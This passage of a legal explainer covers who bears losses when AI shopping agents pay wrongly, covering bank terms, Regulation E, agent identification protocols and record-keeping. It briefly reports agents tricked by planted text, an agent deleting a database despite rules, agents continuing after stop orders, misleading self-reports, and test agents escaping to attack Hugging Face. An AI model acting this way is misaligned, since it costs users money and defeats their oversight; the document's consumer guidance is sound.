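Amazon replies that services acting for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon also has a commercial interest. It complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, though a customer might see bypassing them as an advantage.

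In comments published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if every site can set legally binding barriers, people could face serious liability for not checking the rules of each site they visit. He also thinks site operators need some power to exclude hostile software, but he expects them to claim more than they need.

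A customer's right to choose an agent is easier to defend when mistakes affect only that customer. A mistaken transfer also affects the bank, which has to investigate disputes, and a payment to the wrong account can be hard to recover. This justifies stricter conditions for transfers than for reading a balance or comparing prices.

### Agents that identify themselves

Businesses can't set different rules for agents unless they can recognise them. Only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI, according to PYMNTS Intelligence research cited in PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*.

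The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is a user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to describe itself. Perplexity declined to use one that would have told Amazon when the Assistant was active. Amazon could have used the string to block the Assistant, so an agent that identifies itself risks being shut out of a site it might otherwise have entered. The string is also easy to copy, which is why schemes such as Visa's use digital signatures.

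Meta and Sierra, a customer service software company, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, in October 2026. It gives agents a reason to identify themselves. An example on the protocol's website shows how a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, let it see reservations after the user signs in, and require the user's approval for a booking. The hotel could then admit the agent without letting it do everything the guest can do.

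poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, describes a visit under the first draft:

1. The agent reads a file on the company's site that lists the available services and ways to sign in.
2. It starts as a guest, which is enough to check stock or ask about returns.
3. If the task needs an account, the customer signs in on the company's page or uses credentials already set up with the agent.
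4. The customer chooses read-only access or permission to make changes.

Permission to make changes doesn't set a spending limit, so the owner still needs a payment method with its own cap. The Personal Agent Protocol doesn't yet include signed approvals or payments tied to them, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean account of version 1.0, which came out in November.

Adoption is broad, at least nominally. According to Sierra, every Shopify shop now publishes a Poppy file automatically, and Muse looks for one on each site it visits. More than 100 organisations are helping to design the protocol, but the early partners named in The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* include none of the six financial institutions in the table above.

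The files don't always work with the current version. According to the Korean account, three Shopify shops and Mercury, a financial services company, were all publishing version 0.4 on 17 November. That version is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 couldn't use their files. Before giving the agent a login, an owner can easily test for this by asking it to check an item's stock as a guest.

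## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

Suppose a user asks an agent for a flight under $500, and the agent buys one for $520. If the user takes the flight anyway, the mistake costs $20. If the flight is no use to them and the airline won't refund it, the mistake costs $520. The user, the bank, the airline or the company behind the agent could bear that loss, depending on how the agent paid and what went wrong.

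The table shows who would probably bear the loss in the US if the user doesn't use the ticket. In the "tricked" column, planted text leads the agent to buy the ticket for a stranger. In the last column, a thief buys the ticket with a stolen login or card number, without using the agent.

| Payment method | The agent exceeds its limit | An outsider tricks the agent | A thief uses stolen details |
|---|---|---|---|
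| Debit card or transfer from a personal account | The user | Unsettled | The bank, except for $50 to $500 if the user reports it in time |
| Personal credit card | The user, unless a dispute succeeds | Unsettled | The card issuer or the airline, except for up to $50 |
| Wire from a business account | The business | The business, if the bank followed the agreed security checks | Usually the business, on the same condition |

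Two entries are unsettled partly because no court or regulator has ruled on whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer has authorised, as Realtid's *Bankerna* reported in November 2026.

### Paying from a personal bank account

Regulation E, the federal regulation that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and most electronic payments from consumers' accounts. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

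A user who takes the $520 flight has received a benefit, so the claim fails. A user who doesn't fly could argue that the agent only had authority to spend less than $500.

The main obstacle is an exception for people to whom the consumer has given an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. Their transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that they may no longer make them. The official commentary on Regulation E applies this exception to a relative or co-worker who spends more than the consumer allowed, and makes the consumer liable for the full amount. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an overview by the law firm Goodwin, reaches the same result for AI agents. The user would therefore bear the whole $520, not only the $20 above the limit.

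The notice has to reach the bank. If the user deletes the agent's app on Monday but the agent's provider still has the card number, a purchase on Tuesday could still fall under the exception.

Regulation E also lets consumers dispute an incorrect transfer. This would help if the bank sent $5,200 for the airline's $520 charge, but not if it sent the right amount for the wrong ticket.

#### Stolen logins and the loss caps

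The exception doesn't apply when someone steals the account details and uses them. In one of the CFPB's examples, a consumer shares account details with a company, and a fraudster hacks the company's computers and uses the details to send money. The CFPB classes that transfer as unauthorised. The company in this example could easily be an agent's provider.

The user may still owe part of the loss, depending on how quickly they report the theft. Benton (2025) explains the calculation in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. Suppose the user learns on Monday that a thief has their login, and the thief buys one $520 ticket.

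| The thief buys the ticket | The user tells the bank | Most the user can owe |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Wednesday | $50 |
| Tuesday | Friday | $50 |
| Thursday | Friday | $500 |

The user has two business days after learning of the theft, until the end of Wednesday, to report it. A late report costs the user more only if the thief spends money after that deadline and the bank shows that a timely report would have prevented the payment.

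The user's liability for some later losses has no cap. If the user ignores a statement showing the first theft, and the thief buys another $520 ticket more than 60 days after the bank sent the statement, the user can owe the full price of the second ticket. The bank must allow more time to report the theft if, for example, the user was in hospital.

Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a debit card (Benton's example), doesn't raise these caps. A user who leaves a bank password in an unprotected file should have the same protection if a thief finds it, but a user who gives the password to an agent may fall under the exception. The debit card networks also usually promise that customers will owe nothing for unauthorised payments.

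### Whether software is a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so software does not count as a person. The regulation could plausibly apply to an agent in two ways.

One could treat the agent as the user's tool, much like a browser. On this reading, the user initiated the purchase, so no other person made an unauthorised transfer. One could also treat the company that runs the agent as the person who made the transfer. The exception then applies because the user gave that company the means of access. Either way, the user bears the loss when the agent simply overspends.

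A transfer counts as unauthorised only if a person initiated it. A user might argue that the exception can't apply because software isn't a person who can be given an access device, but the user has no claim if no person initiated the transfer.

The two readings can lead to different results when a fraudster tricks the agent into buying the $520 ticket. If the agent is a tool, the fraudster arguably initiated the payment by taking control of the agent. This resembles another CFPB example, in which a fraudster hacks a consumer's phone and pays with its mobile wallet. The bank could reply that the fraudster never had the login and that the user's own software placed the order. If the agent's provider is the person, the bank can argue more simply that the company the user gave access to made the payment, even though someone had deceived its software.

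The tool reading is more natural for an agent that runs on the user's own computer, because no company receives the login. The Ninth Circuit also classed Perplexity's Assistant as a tool, but it was interpreting a hacking law. The tool reading could be worse for users who want to withdraw an agent's permission, because the notice rule refers to transfers by a person and a bank might argue that the rule doesn't apply to a tool.

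Goodwin calls the division of losses between users and their banks largely settled. That seems right for overspending, but too strong when an outsider has manipulated the agent. The Consumer Bankers Association is more cautious, and warns that the limits on consumers' liability "may not apply when agents are involved". Its members are banks, which would benefit if the limits didn't apply.

### Paying by credit card

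The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cap a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but they define authority more broadly than Regulation E does. A payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority.

Actual authority depends on what the principal has told the agent, and implied authority covers whatever else the job reasonably requires. Apparent authority depends on what the principal's conduct leads an outsider to believe. The user's agent had no actual authority to pay $520 because its limit was $500. But the user gave it a working card, and the airline had no reason to suspect a limit, so the agent arguably had apparent authority. A Citibank credit card agreement also makes cardholders responsible for transactions by people they have allowed to use the account, even if they didn't intend to be.

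Credit cards offer a separate way to dispute a charge for goods or services that the cardholder didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The cardholder can withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates, whereas a debit card payment has already left the account.

The $520 ticket is a weak case for such a dispute, because the airline sold what the agent ordered. Goodwin expects some customers who regret a purchase to claim a failure of acceptance or delivery. If they succeed, the merchant usually bears the loss, and a merchant with too many disputes can face penalties or lose its payment processor.

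### Whether the airline can hold the user to the ticket

A refund from a bank doesn't necessarily cancel the contract with the airline. If the user agreed to buy the ticket, the airline might still claim the price.

The first thing to check is whether the user can cancel. If a customer books directly with an airline at least a week before departure, US rules generally require the airline to either hold the fare for 24 hours or allow free cancellation within that time.

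After that, the agent's authority again determines whether the contract binds the user. The user's private instruction doesn't bind an airline that never saw it, so apparent authority would probably be enough to bind the user. The result could change if the agent had shown the airline a mandate with a $500 maximum, because the airline would then have known that the agent wasn't allowed to pay $520. Taking the flight would also tend to make the purchase binding, since the user would be accepting what the agent had done.

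These rules cover people and organisations that act for others. Under the standard American summary of agency law, a computer program can't be an agent in that legal sense. Courts could apply the same ideas by analogy or treat the program's actions as the user's own. This makes little difference for the $520 ticket.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows an "electronic agent" to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. So the user also can't reject the ticket merely because they never saw the order.

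The act also lets an individual undo the effect of an error they made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it.

This rule was designed for someone who types "22" tickets instead of "2" on a site that takes the order immediately. With the $520 flight, the user's agent, rather than the user, dealt with the airline's software and made the error. The user could argue that if the agent's purchases count as their own, its errors should too. Their claim would still be weaker if the site showed the total before payment, as airline sites usually do, because the agent then had a chance to correct the error.

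#### When the company's own software is wrong

The mistake could also be the airline's. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in British Columbia, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and claim a reduced fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

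The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it carelessly gave Moffatt false information on which he reasonably relied, although people often cite the case as an example of a chatbot binding a company to a contract. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Even so, under its reasoning, if the airline's chatbot had told the agent that the final price of the $520 flight would be $480, the user might be able to claim the $40 difference. They would have to persuade a court that it is reasonable to rely on a chatbot through another piece of software.

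### What the banks' new terms say

Citi, Wells Fargo and Chase rewrote their online terms in autumn 2026 to make customers responsible for outside agents. If only those terms applied, the user would bear nearly every loss in the first row of the table.

The clearest example is Section H of the online agreement from Citi (2026), added in November. If a customer gives an agent their login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, even when it conflicts with the customer's instructions. If the login leaks from the agent to someone else, Citi treats that person's use of it as authorised too. Citi disclaims any obligation to investigate whether such actions were valid.

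Section H makes the customer responsible for an agent's errors and for actions beyond its authority "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". That reservation appears only in the sentence about errors and excess authority, not in the one about leaked logins. The section doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

Wells Fargo's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), tells customers that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as if they came from the customer. The agreement itself is firmer. Its new Section 15 treats all transactions that an agent initiates as authorised and disclaims any duty to monitor them, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

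Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) counts all actions by a customer's delegate as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", and makes the customer responsible for them unless the law prohibits it. Realtid reports a new requirement that the customer revoke the agent's permission in time, keep proof of having done so, and show it if the bank asks. The customer remains responsible until the bank has received notice.

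Realtid says that Chase changed its similar terms on 27 October 2026, while National Law Review says that they take effect on 1 January 2027. Chase most likely published the new terms in October with notice that they would apply from January, since only National Law Review describes its date as an effective date. The 18 March edition of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) predates both. A customer whose agent bought the flight in December should keep a copy of the agreement that applied on the day of purchase.

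### Why these terms can't remove consumers' rights

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act prohibits any agreement that waives a right the act gives consumers. The CFPB adds that an agreement that tries to restrict those rights violates the act. Without this rule, a bank could use its terms to make customers liable for every theft, despite the $50 and $500 caps.

Citi's clause about leaked logins is the easiest to test against the act. If a hacker steals a consumer's login from an agent's provider and buys the $520 ticket, the CFPB's examples suggest that the transfer is unauthorised, regardless of the clause. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* describes the customer as fully at fault even if someone hacks the agent. That fairly describes the terms, but the outcome may be different under the law.

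A bank can't use such terms to avoid an investigation either. Once a consumer reports an error in time, the bank must investigate promptly, and it can't wait for the consumer to send more information. If it finds an error, it must correct the error within one business day. The act also puts the burden on the bank to show that a disputed transfer was authorised.

Under Regulation E, the exception for a person ends when the customer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. Wells Fargo's demand for proof that the agent's permission has also ended elsewhere appears to add a condition that isn't in the regulation. The demand is understandable, because customers can revoke an agent's permission where the bank can't see it. Keeping proof is still sensible for the customer, since it could settle a dispute quickly.

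The banks' best argument is that their terms describe what customers have authorised and don't waive any rights. The CFPB accepts that a consumer can give a third party actual authority to make transfers, so a customer who agrees that "everything my agent does is authorised" might seem to have given unlimited authority. But if a standard clause could always create authority, banks could use it to avoid the ban on waivers. The argument is stronger when the customer chose to give an agent access and the agent overspent, where the exception already favours the bank. It is much weaker when a stranger stole the login.

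### Businesses have less protection

These limits on contracts protect consumers. If a company's agent instead books the flight for an employee and pays a travel agency by wire, the payment falls under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers business payment orders and wires. All 50 states have adopted Article 4A in nearly the same form.

Article 4A allows a bank and its customer to agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The cause of a wrong payment therefore often makes no difference, because an agent that overspends, an agent tricked by an outsider and a thief with a stolen login can all pass the same check.

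If a thief makes the payment, the company can recover the money by proving that the payment was caused neither by someone it had trusted with payments nor by someone who got access through a source it controlled. The company would probably fail this test if the thief copied a login from the agent's files on the company's own computer. It would have a better argument if the login was copied from the agent provider's servers.

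The security procedures in Citi's agreement include the usual login, and the bank may add a telephone call or an authorisation code for a transfer. The customer agrees that these procedures are commercially reasonable, although a court can still decide that they aren't. Under the agreement, the procedures are not intended to detect errors in the customer's instructions.

Article 4A protects customers from some overpayments, but only if the agreed procedure was meant to detect the error and following it would have done so. If a company's agent sends $5,200 instead of $520, the company doesn't have this protection when the procedure checks only who sent the instruction.

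Citi also lets customers use one login for personal and business accounts, at their own risk. Someone who gives an agent this login to pay household bills may also give it access to a business account, where the $50 and $500 caps don't apply.

### EU and UK rules

In Europe, the same mistake might be an agent choosing a €520 flight despite a €500 limit. The EU's second Payment Services Directive generally requires two proofs of identity for online payments, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the approval must be linked to the amount and the recipient. This gives the user a last chance to notice the price, but if they see "€520" on their phone and approve it, the payment is authorised, however badly the agent chose.

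The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if somebody used a lost or stolen card or login. The UK has kept similar rules since leaving the EU, with a £35 limit.

European customers can lose the whole amount if they are grossly negligent, so in that respect they have less protection than Americans. A bank could argue that giving an agent both a password and access to the codes sent to a phone is grossly negligent. The customer would reply that millions of people use such products as intended. The strength of that reply would depend partly on what warnings the bank had given.

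A rule that suits agents better gives customers eight weeks to ask for a refund if the seller initiated the payment, the customer hadn't approved an exact amount, and the amount was higher than they could reasonably have expected. A user who had authorised the airline to charge whatever fare the agent found could try to claim a refund this way. They would have to show that they couldn't reasonably have expected a fare of €520, which is difficult when they had been willing to pay nearly €500.

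The UK also requires banks to reimburse many people, up to £85,000 per claim, when a fraudster tricks them into sending a bank transfer within the UK. The scheme doesn't cover card payments. It covers customers whom a fraudster deceived, so it's unclear whether it would apply when the fraudster deceived only the customer's agent. EU lawmakers reached a deal in November 2025 to replace the directive.

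### Cover that a company chooses to offer

A company can promise its customers more than the law requires. American Express has said that its service for purchases through certain AI agents "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error", according to CBS News. The company also plans to verify the agent's identity when the agent makes a purchase.

If American Express supports the user's agent and a record shows the $500 limit, this promise would probably cover the $520 flight. The user wouldn't have to prove that the payment was legally unauthorised. The promise probably wouldn't help someone who gave their card number to an unsupported agent.

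The word "error" leaves room for disagreement. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's criteria but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user would call this an error, but the agent's provider could say the agent followed every instruction.

Retailers have the opposite incentive and can write terms that treat every order from an agent as the customer's own. Large retailers may also be able to make the agent's provider pay for disputes, but smaller ones seldom have the bargaining power. Goodwin advises merchants to show their conditions clearly before the agent completes a purchase, so the user can see, for example, that a ticket is non-refundable.

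### Claiming against the agent's provider

A user who recovers nothing from the bank or the airline may seek compensation from the company behind the agent. Goodwin sees the greatest legal uncertainty here, because the payment laws don't specify what this company owes its user. Courts would have to apply general principles of contract and agency law to what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Following the card networks' rules may protect the company from the networks' penalties, but it doesn't prevent a user from suing.

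The user has a fairly good case over the $520 flight if they entered $500 as a firm limit. How much they lost is less certain. If the agent overlooked a suitable flight at $490, the user lost $30. If no flight under $500 existed, the agent should have bought nothing. In that case, a user who didn't want the ticket lost $520, but one who took the flight may have lost nothing, since they paid its normal price.

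The company could rely on its own terms, or on a warning like Google's that users are responsible for what its agent does. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act's ban on waivers wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the user's claim would be about the agent's performance, not rights under the act.

Some agent companies may come under the act themselves. The CFPB counts a company as a financial institution if it holds a consumer's account, or if it issues a means of access to one and agrees to provide electronic transfers. An agent company that offered its own wallet could qualify and would then have to investigate reported errors. One that only typed the user's card number into the airline's website probably wouldn't qualify.

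A loss of $20 or even $520 rarely justifies hiring a lawyer. If 100,000 users each lost $20, together they could claim $2 million, but companies often require private arbitration and forbid group lawsuits. Wells Fargo's online agreement does both for most disputes. If agent companies use similar terms, few of these cases will reach a court that could settle the law.

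## Keeping records, revoking access and recovering money

Few people will sue over a $520 ticket, so their recovery depends largely on how quickly they act and what they can prove. In Kiplinger, Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, advises anyone whose agent has bought the wrong thing to contact the bank, dispute the charge in writing, revoke the agent's access and take screenshots of all transactions. The order matters if the agent can still spend.

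Suppose an owner asks a shopping agent to find a shirt for less than $30 without buying it. The agent buys a $28 shirt and also joins the shop's members' club for $12 a month. The owner should then:

1. Stop the agent. It is better to end the task than to delete the agent, because deleting it may erase its history.
2. Freeze the card or other payment instrument.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials. This means disconnecting it in the shop's settings, signing out all devices and changing any password it used.
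4. Cancel the order and the membership. Some card freezes let recurring charges through, so the membership needs its own cancellation.
5. Tell the bank that the agent may no longer use the account, and ask for a reference number.
6. Save the conversation with the agent, the order page, the emails and the card alerts.
7. Dispute the payment in writing if the shop won't refund it.

One call to the bank can often cover steps 2 and 5. If money is leaving quickly, or has gone by wire or instant transfer, that call should come first. Before cancelling the order, the owner should take a screenshot of any page likely to change.

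### What stays active after the agent stops

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel the permissions that other companies have on file. Luitel (2026) points out in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that an app may still hold a valid access token from an approval weeks earlier. That token can permit a checkout today even if the agent was only told to search.

| What may remain | How it could still cost money | Who can end it |
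|---|---|---|
| Access or refresh token | Other software, or the agent after a restart, can use the account | The service that issued it |
| Logged-in session | Anyone controlling the browser can place orders | The shop or bank, by signing out all devices |
| Open mandate | Whoever has the agent's key can complete a matching purchase | The credential provider, if it allows cancellation; otherwise it expires |
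| Sub-agent | It may keep working with its own copy of a login | Whoever runs it, or the service that accepts the login |
| Subscription | The shop keeps charging | The shop |

An agent can also keep its access for a time after the owner disconnects it. Some services let an access token work until it expires, so an agent with a one-hour token might keep its access for most of an hour. This delay is one reason to freeze the card before revoking the credentials.

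Owners who stop using a service may have to notify their bank as well as the company. Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* (2024) require a customer who stops using a connected company's service to also tell the bank to stop sharing data with that company.

National Law Review advises banks to record the name and provider of any agent a customer reports, and to be able to replace the customer's credentials and reset the list of registered devices. A customer can ask for all of this when calling the bank.

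### A record that can settle a dispute

In Luitel's version of the shirt example, the shop can show that the order came through the customer's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment company can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

A usable record has six parts. The details below are invented.

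| Part | In the shirt example | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Find a shirt for less than $30, but don't buy it | The agent's provider |
| Limits then in force | No purchases; card capped at $50 | The provider, and the card issuer for the cap |
| What the agent saw | A product page with a button marked "Reserve" | The provider, if it saves pages |
| Action | The agent pressed the button at 7:42 p.m. | The provider and the shop |
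| Approval | None | Whoever runs the approval screen |
| Receipt | Order number and a $28 charge | The shop and the payment company |

A copy of the page the agent saw is easy to leave out of the records, but it can show who is at fault. If a button labelled "Reserve" actually placed an order, the owner has a complaint against the shop. Without the copy, the agent would seem to have ignored its instruction.

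A record of the agent's limits needs a date because the owner may change them later. A screenshot of today's settings doesn't show whether purchases were turned off when the agent placed an earlier order.

Luitel proposes linking these records with a task reference, a random code sent with every request the agent makes for one job. The agent's provider would turn the user's instruction into rules, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the user would approve them. The provider would then sign a record of the user's account, the agent, the task and the rules. If the agent tried to buy something despite the "no purchase" rule, the shop would check the order against this record at checkout and refuse the sale. Each company would store the same reference, and any helper agent would have to use it too.

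This design would have prevented the purchase as well as documented it. If the provider had translated the user's words into rules badly, investigators could compare the rules with the original words. But shops would have to install software that sometimes blocks a sale. Luitel describes how the system could work but doesn't report a test of it. For now, an owner can keep a simple record by hand by saving the order number and the card alert with the conversation that led to them.

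Luitel also wants each company's record to be tamper-evident, so that others can detect later changes. A common method is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry. If somebody edits the entry for 7:42 p.m., its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A company could still edit an entry and recompute all the later hashes, so somebody else should keep a copy of the latest hash. The method also can't show that an entry was true when the company wrote it.

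### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

If the owner asks why it bought the shirt, the agent will probably give a fluent answer, but that answer may not describe the real cause, as with the "confession" in the PocketOS case. An agent that has lost its memory in a crash, as Lobstar Wilde did, would have to guess. If planted text caused the purchase, the same text could also influence the explanation.

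Even a simple report of what happened can be wrong, as when Operator understated the cost of Fowler's eggs.

The agent's explanation can still help the owner decide which records to check. If the agent claims that a page offered a free reservation, the owner can check the saved copy of that page. A bank or shop has little reason to accept the claim without that copy.

### Wells Fargo's demand for proof

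*Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bank's new terms make customers responsible for "properly and timely revoking any authorization" they have given an agent, and for proving on request that they have done so. According to Realtid, American Banker believes Wells Fargo is the first bank to tie a customer's liability to such proof. The bank told American Banker that it can't always see when a customer revokes an agent's permission elsewhere.

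Wells Fargo's rule for human delegates is simpler. Under its May agreement, a delegate's transactions count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act. The provision doesn't require proof. The bank offers its own tools for appointing and removing delegates, so it should already have a record when a customer uses them.

How hard the new requirement is to meet depends on how the agent got access. If the agent used the customer's password, the customer can change it, and the bank's systems should show when. If the customer disconnected the agent only at the provider, the best evidence is a dated confirmation from the provider. A customer who only deleted an app may have no evidence. The word "timely" also leaves room for argument about how long a customer can wait.

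Wells Fargo could remove much of this burden by keeping a register of customers' agents with a "remove" button, which would give the bank and the customer the same dated record. Faisal reports that the bank has reserved the right to make customers register their agents. According to a David Sacks post quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), American Express already has an authorised connection in Muse that lets users grant, limit and revoke access.

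The requirement may also apply to more software than customers expect. Faisal notes that the definition of an agent includes even non-autonomous software and could cover a scheduled bookkeeping script. A small company that retires such a script should therefore keep proof that it closed the script's access.

### An agent that continues after being told to stop

Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked in the American Banker article what happens if the agent carries on even though the customer has done everything correctly and can show that the agent received an order to stop.

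A stop order typed into a chat may not work, because it is just another instruction to the model, and agents sometimes break instructions. The Blaze mentions that Cursor deleted a company database despite rules against destructive actions. The case shows that a written prohibition can fail, but The Blaze doesn't report that the agent ignored an order to stop. A stop order can also arrive in the middle of a payment or fail to reach a sub-agent.

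Suppose the following happens with a Wells Fargo personal account:

- 9:00: the owner tells the agent to stop.
- 9:10: the agent pays $300.
- 9:30: the owner tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission.
- 9:40: the agent pays another $300.

Under the bank's terms, the customer loses the first $300 because the bank hadn't yet received notice. The customer could try to recover it from the agent's provider, and a saved copy of the 9:00 order would be the main evidence.

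The customer has a much better case against the bank for the second payment. The bank's May terms for human delegates allow it a reasonable opportunity to act, and it might argue that ten minutes wasn't enough. It might also dispute whether Regulation E's rule about notice applies to software.

The provider was in the best position to prevent both payments. It can shut down the program and delete the stored login without any action by the model, so a stop button should do that rather than just send the model a message. The bank could have prevented the second payment by blocking transfers when the owner called. If the payments were for goods, the shop might also have cancelled the orders before shipping them. The owner could have prevented both payments by freezing the payment method at 9:00, so owners shouldn't wait after the first step to see whether the agent stops.

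### Records and revocation in the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, a US Senate bill, would give users of some agents a legal right to records and to revocable authority. It covers "custodial user agents", which a user authorises to act in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. Luitel reports that the bill would generally require these agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. The bill would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority and for keeping records that others can audit.

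Warner had circulated a draft in June, and some details of the introduced bill may differ from it. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the draft would require an agent to give the user its records unless the user had previously told it to delete them. It would also bar the agent from passing its authority to anyone else without the user's express, specific and revocable consent. The consent rule would help with sub-agents, since the user would at least know which ones to shut off. The draft would also require agents to register with the FTC before representing a user, according to DLA Piper (2026).

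Tech Policy Press reports that the access rules in Senator Warner's draft bill apply to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, so they would not cover a small shop. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* says that a platform may block an agent once the user revokes consent. A user whose agent won't stop would be better protected if the platform were required to block it.

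The owner of the unwanted shirt could use the bill to get the provider's record of the instruction. But Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. The shop and the payment company could still have records that don't match the provider's.

Warner introduced the US Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 21 July, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The official record, which dates from late July, shows no vote. In presenting the bill, Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Those agents had escaped a test and weren't acting for consumers, so the incident is weak support for the bill's rules on consumers' records.

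### Limiting what the records reveal

A full record of what an agent saw could include the owner's emails, bank balance and address, as well as messages from people who don't know the record exists. A thief who copied it would get much of what the agent could read. Even Luitel's random task reference could let companies link a person's activity across services, so Luitel recommends making it short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

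Providers can also save less. For the shirt, the product page and the checkout are enough to investigate the order, and the provider can remove card numbers and passwords from those pages before storing them. It could send the shop only a hash of the pages, and produce the pages themselves if there is a dispute.

Deleting records protects privacy but can destroy evidence the owner needs. Suppose an agent makes a wrong debit card purchase on 1 March and the bank sends the statement on 31 March. Under Regulation E, the owner generally has 60 days from the statement, until 30 May, to report the error. A provider that deletes its records after 30 days would erase the record of the purchase on the day the bank sends the statement. Keeping records for about three months would cover the whole period. A user who tells the agent to delete everything after each task, as Warner's draft allows, could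 also lose the evidence.

Records of a subscription need to be kept longer, because the owner may have to show years later what the agent agreed to. The terms, the limits and the receipt are enough for that, and they reveal far less than a copy of every screen.
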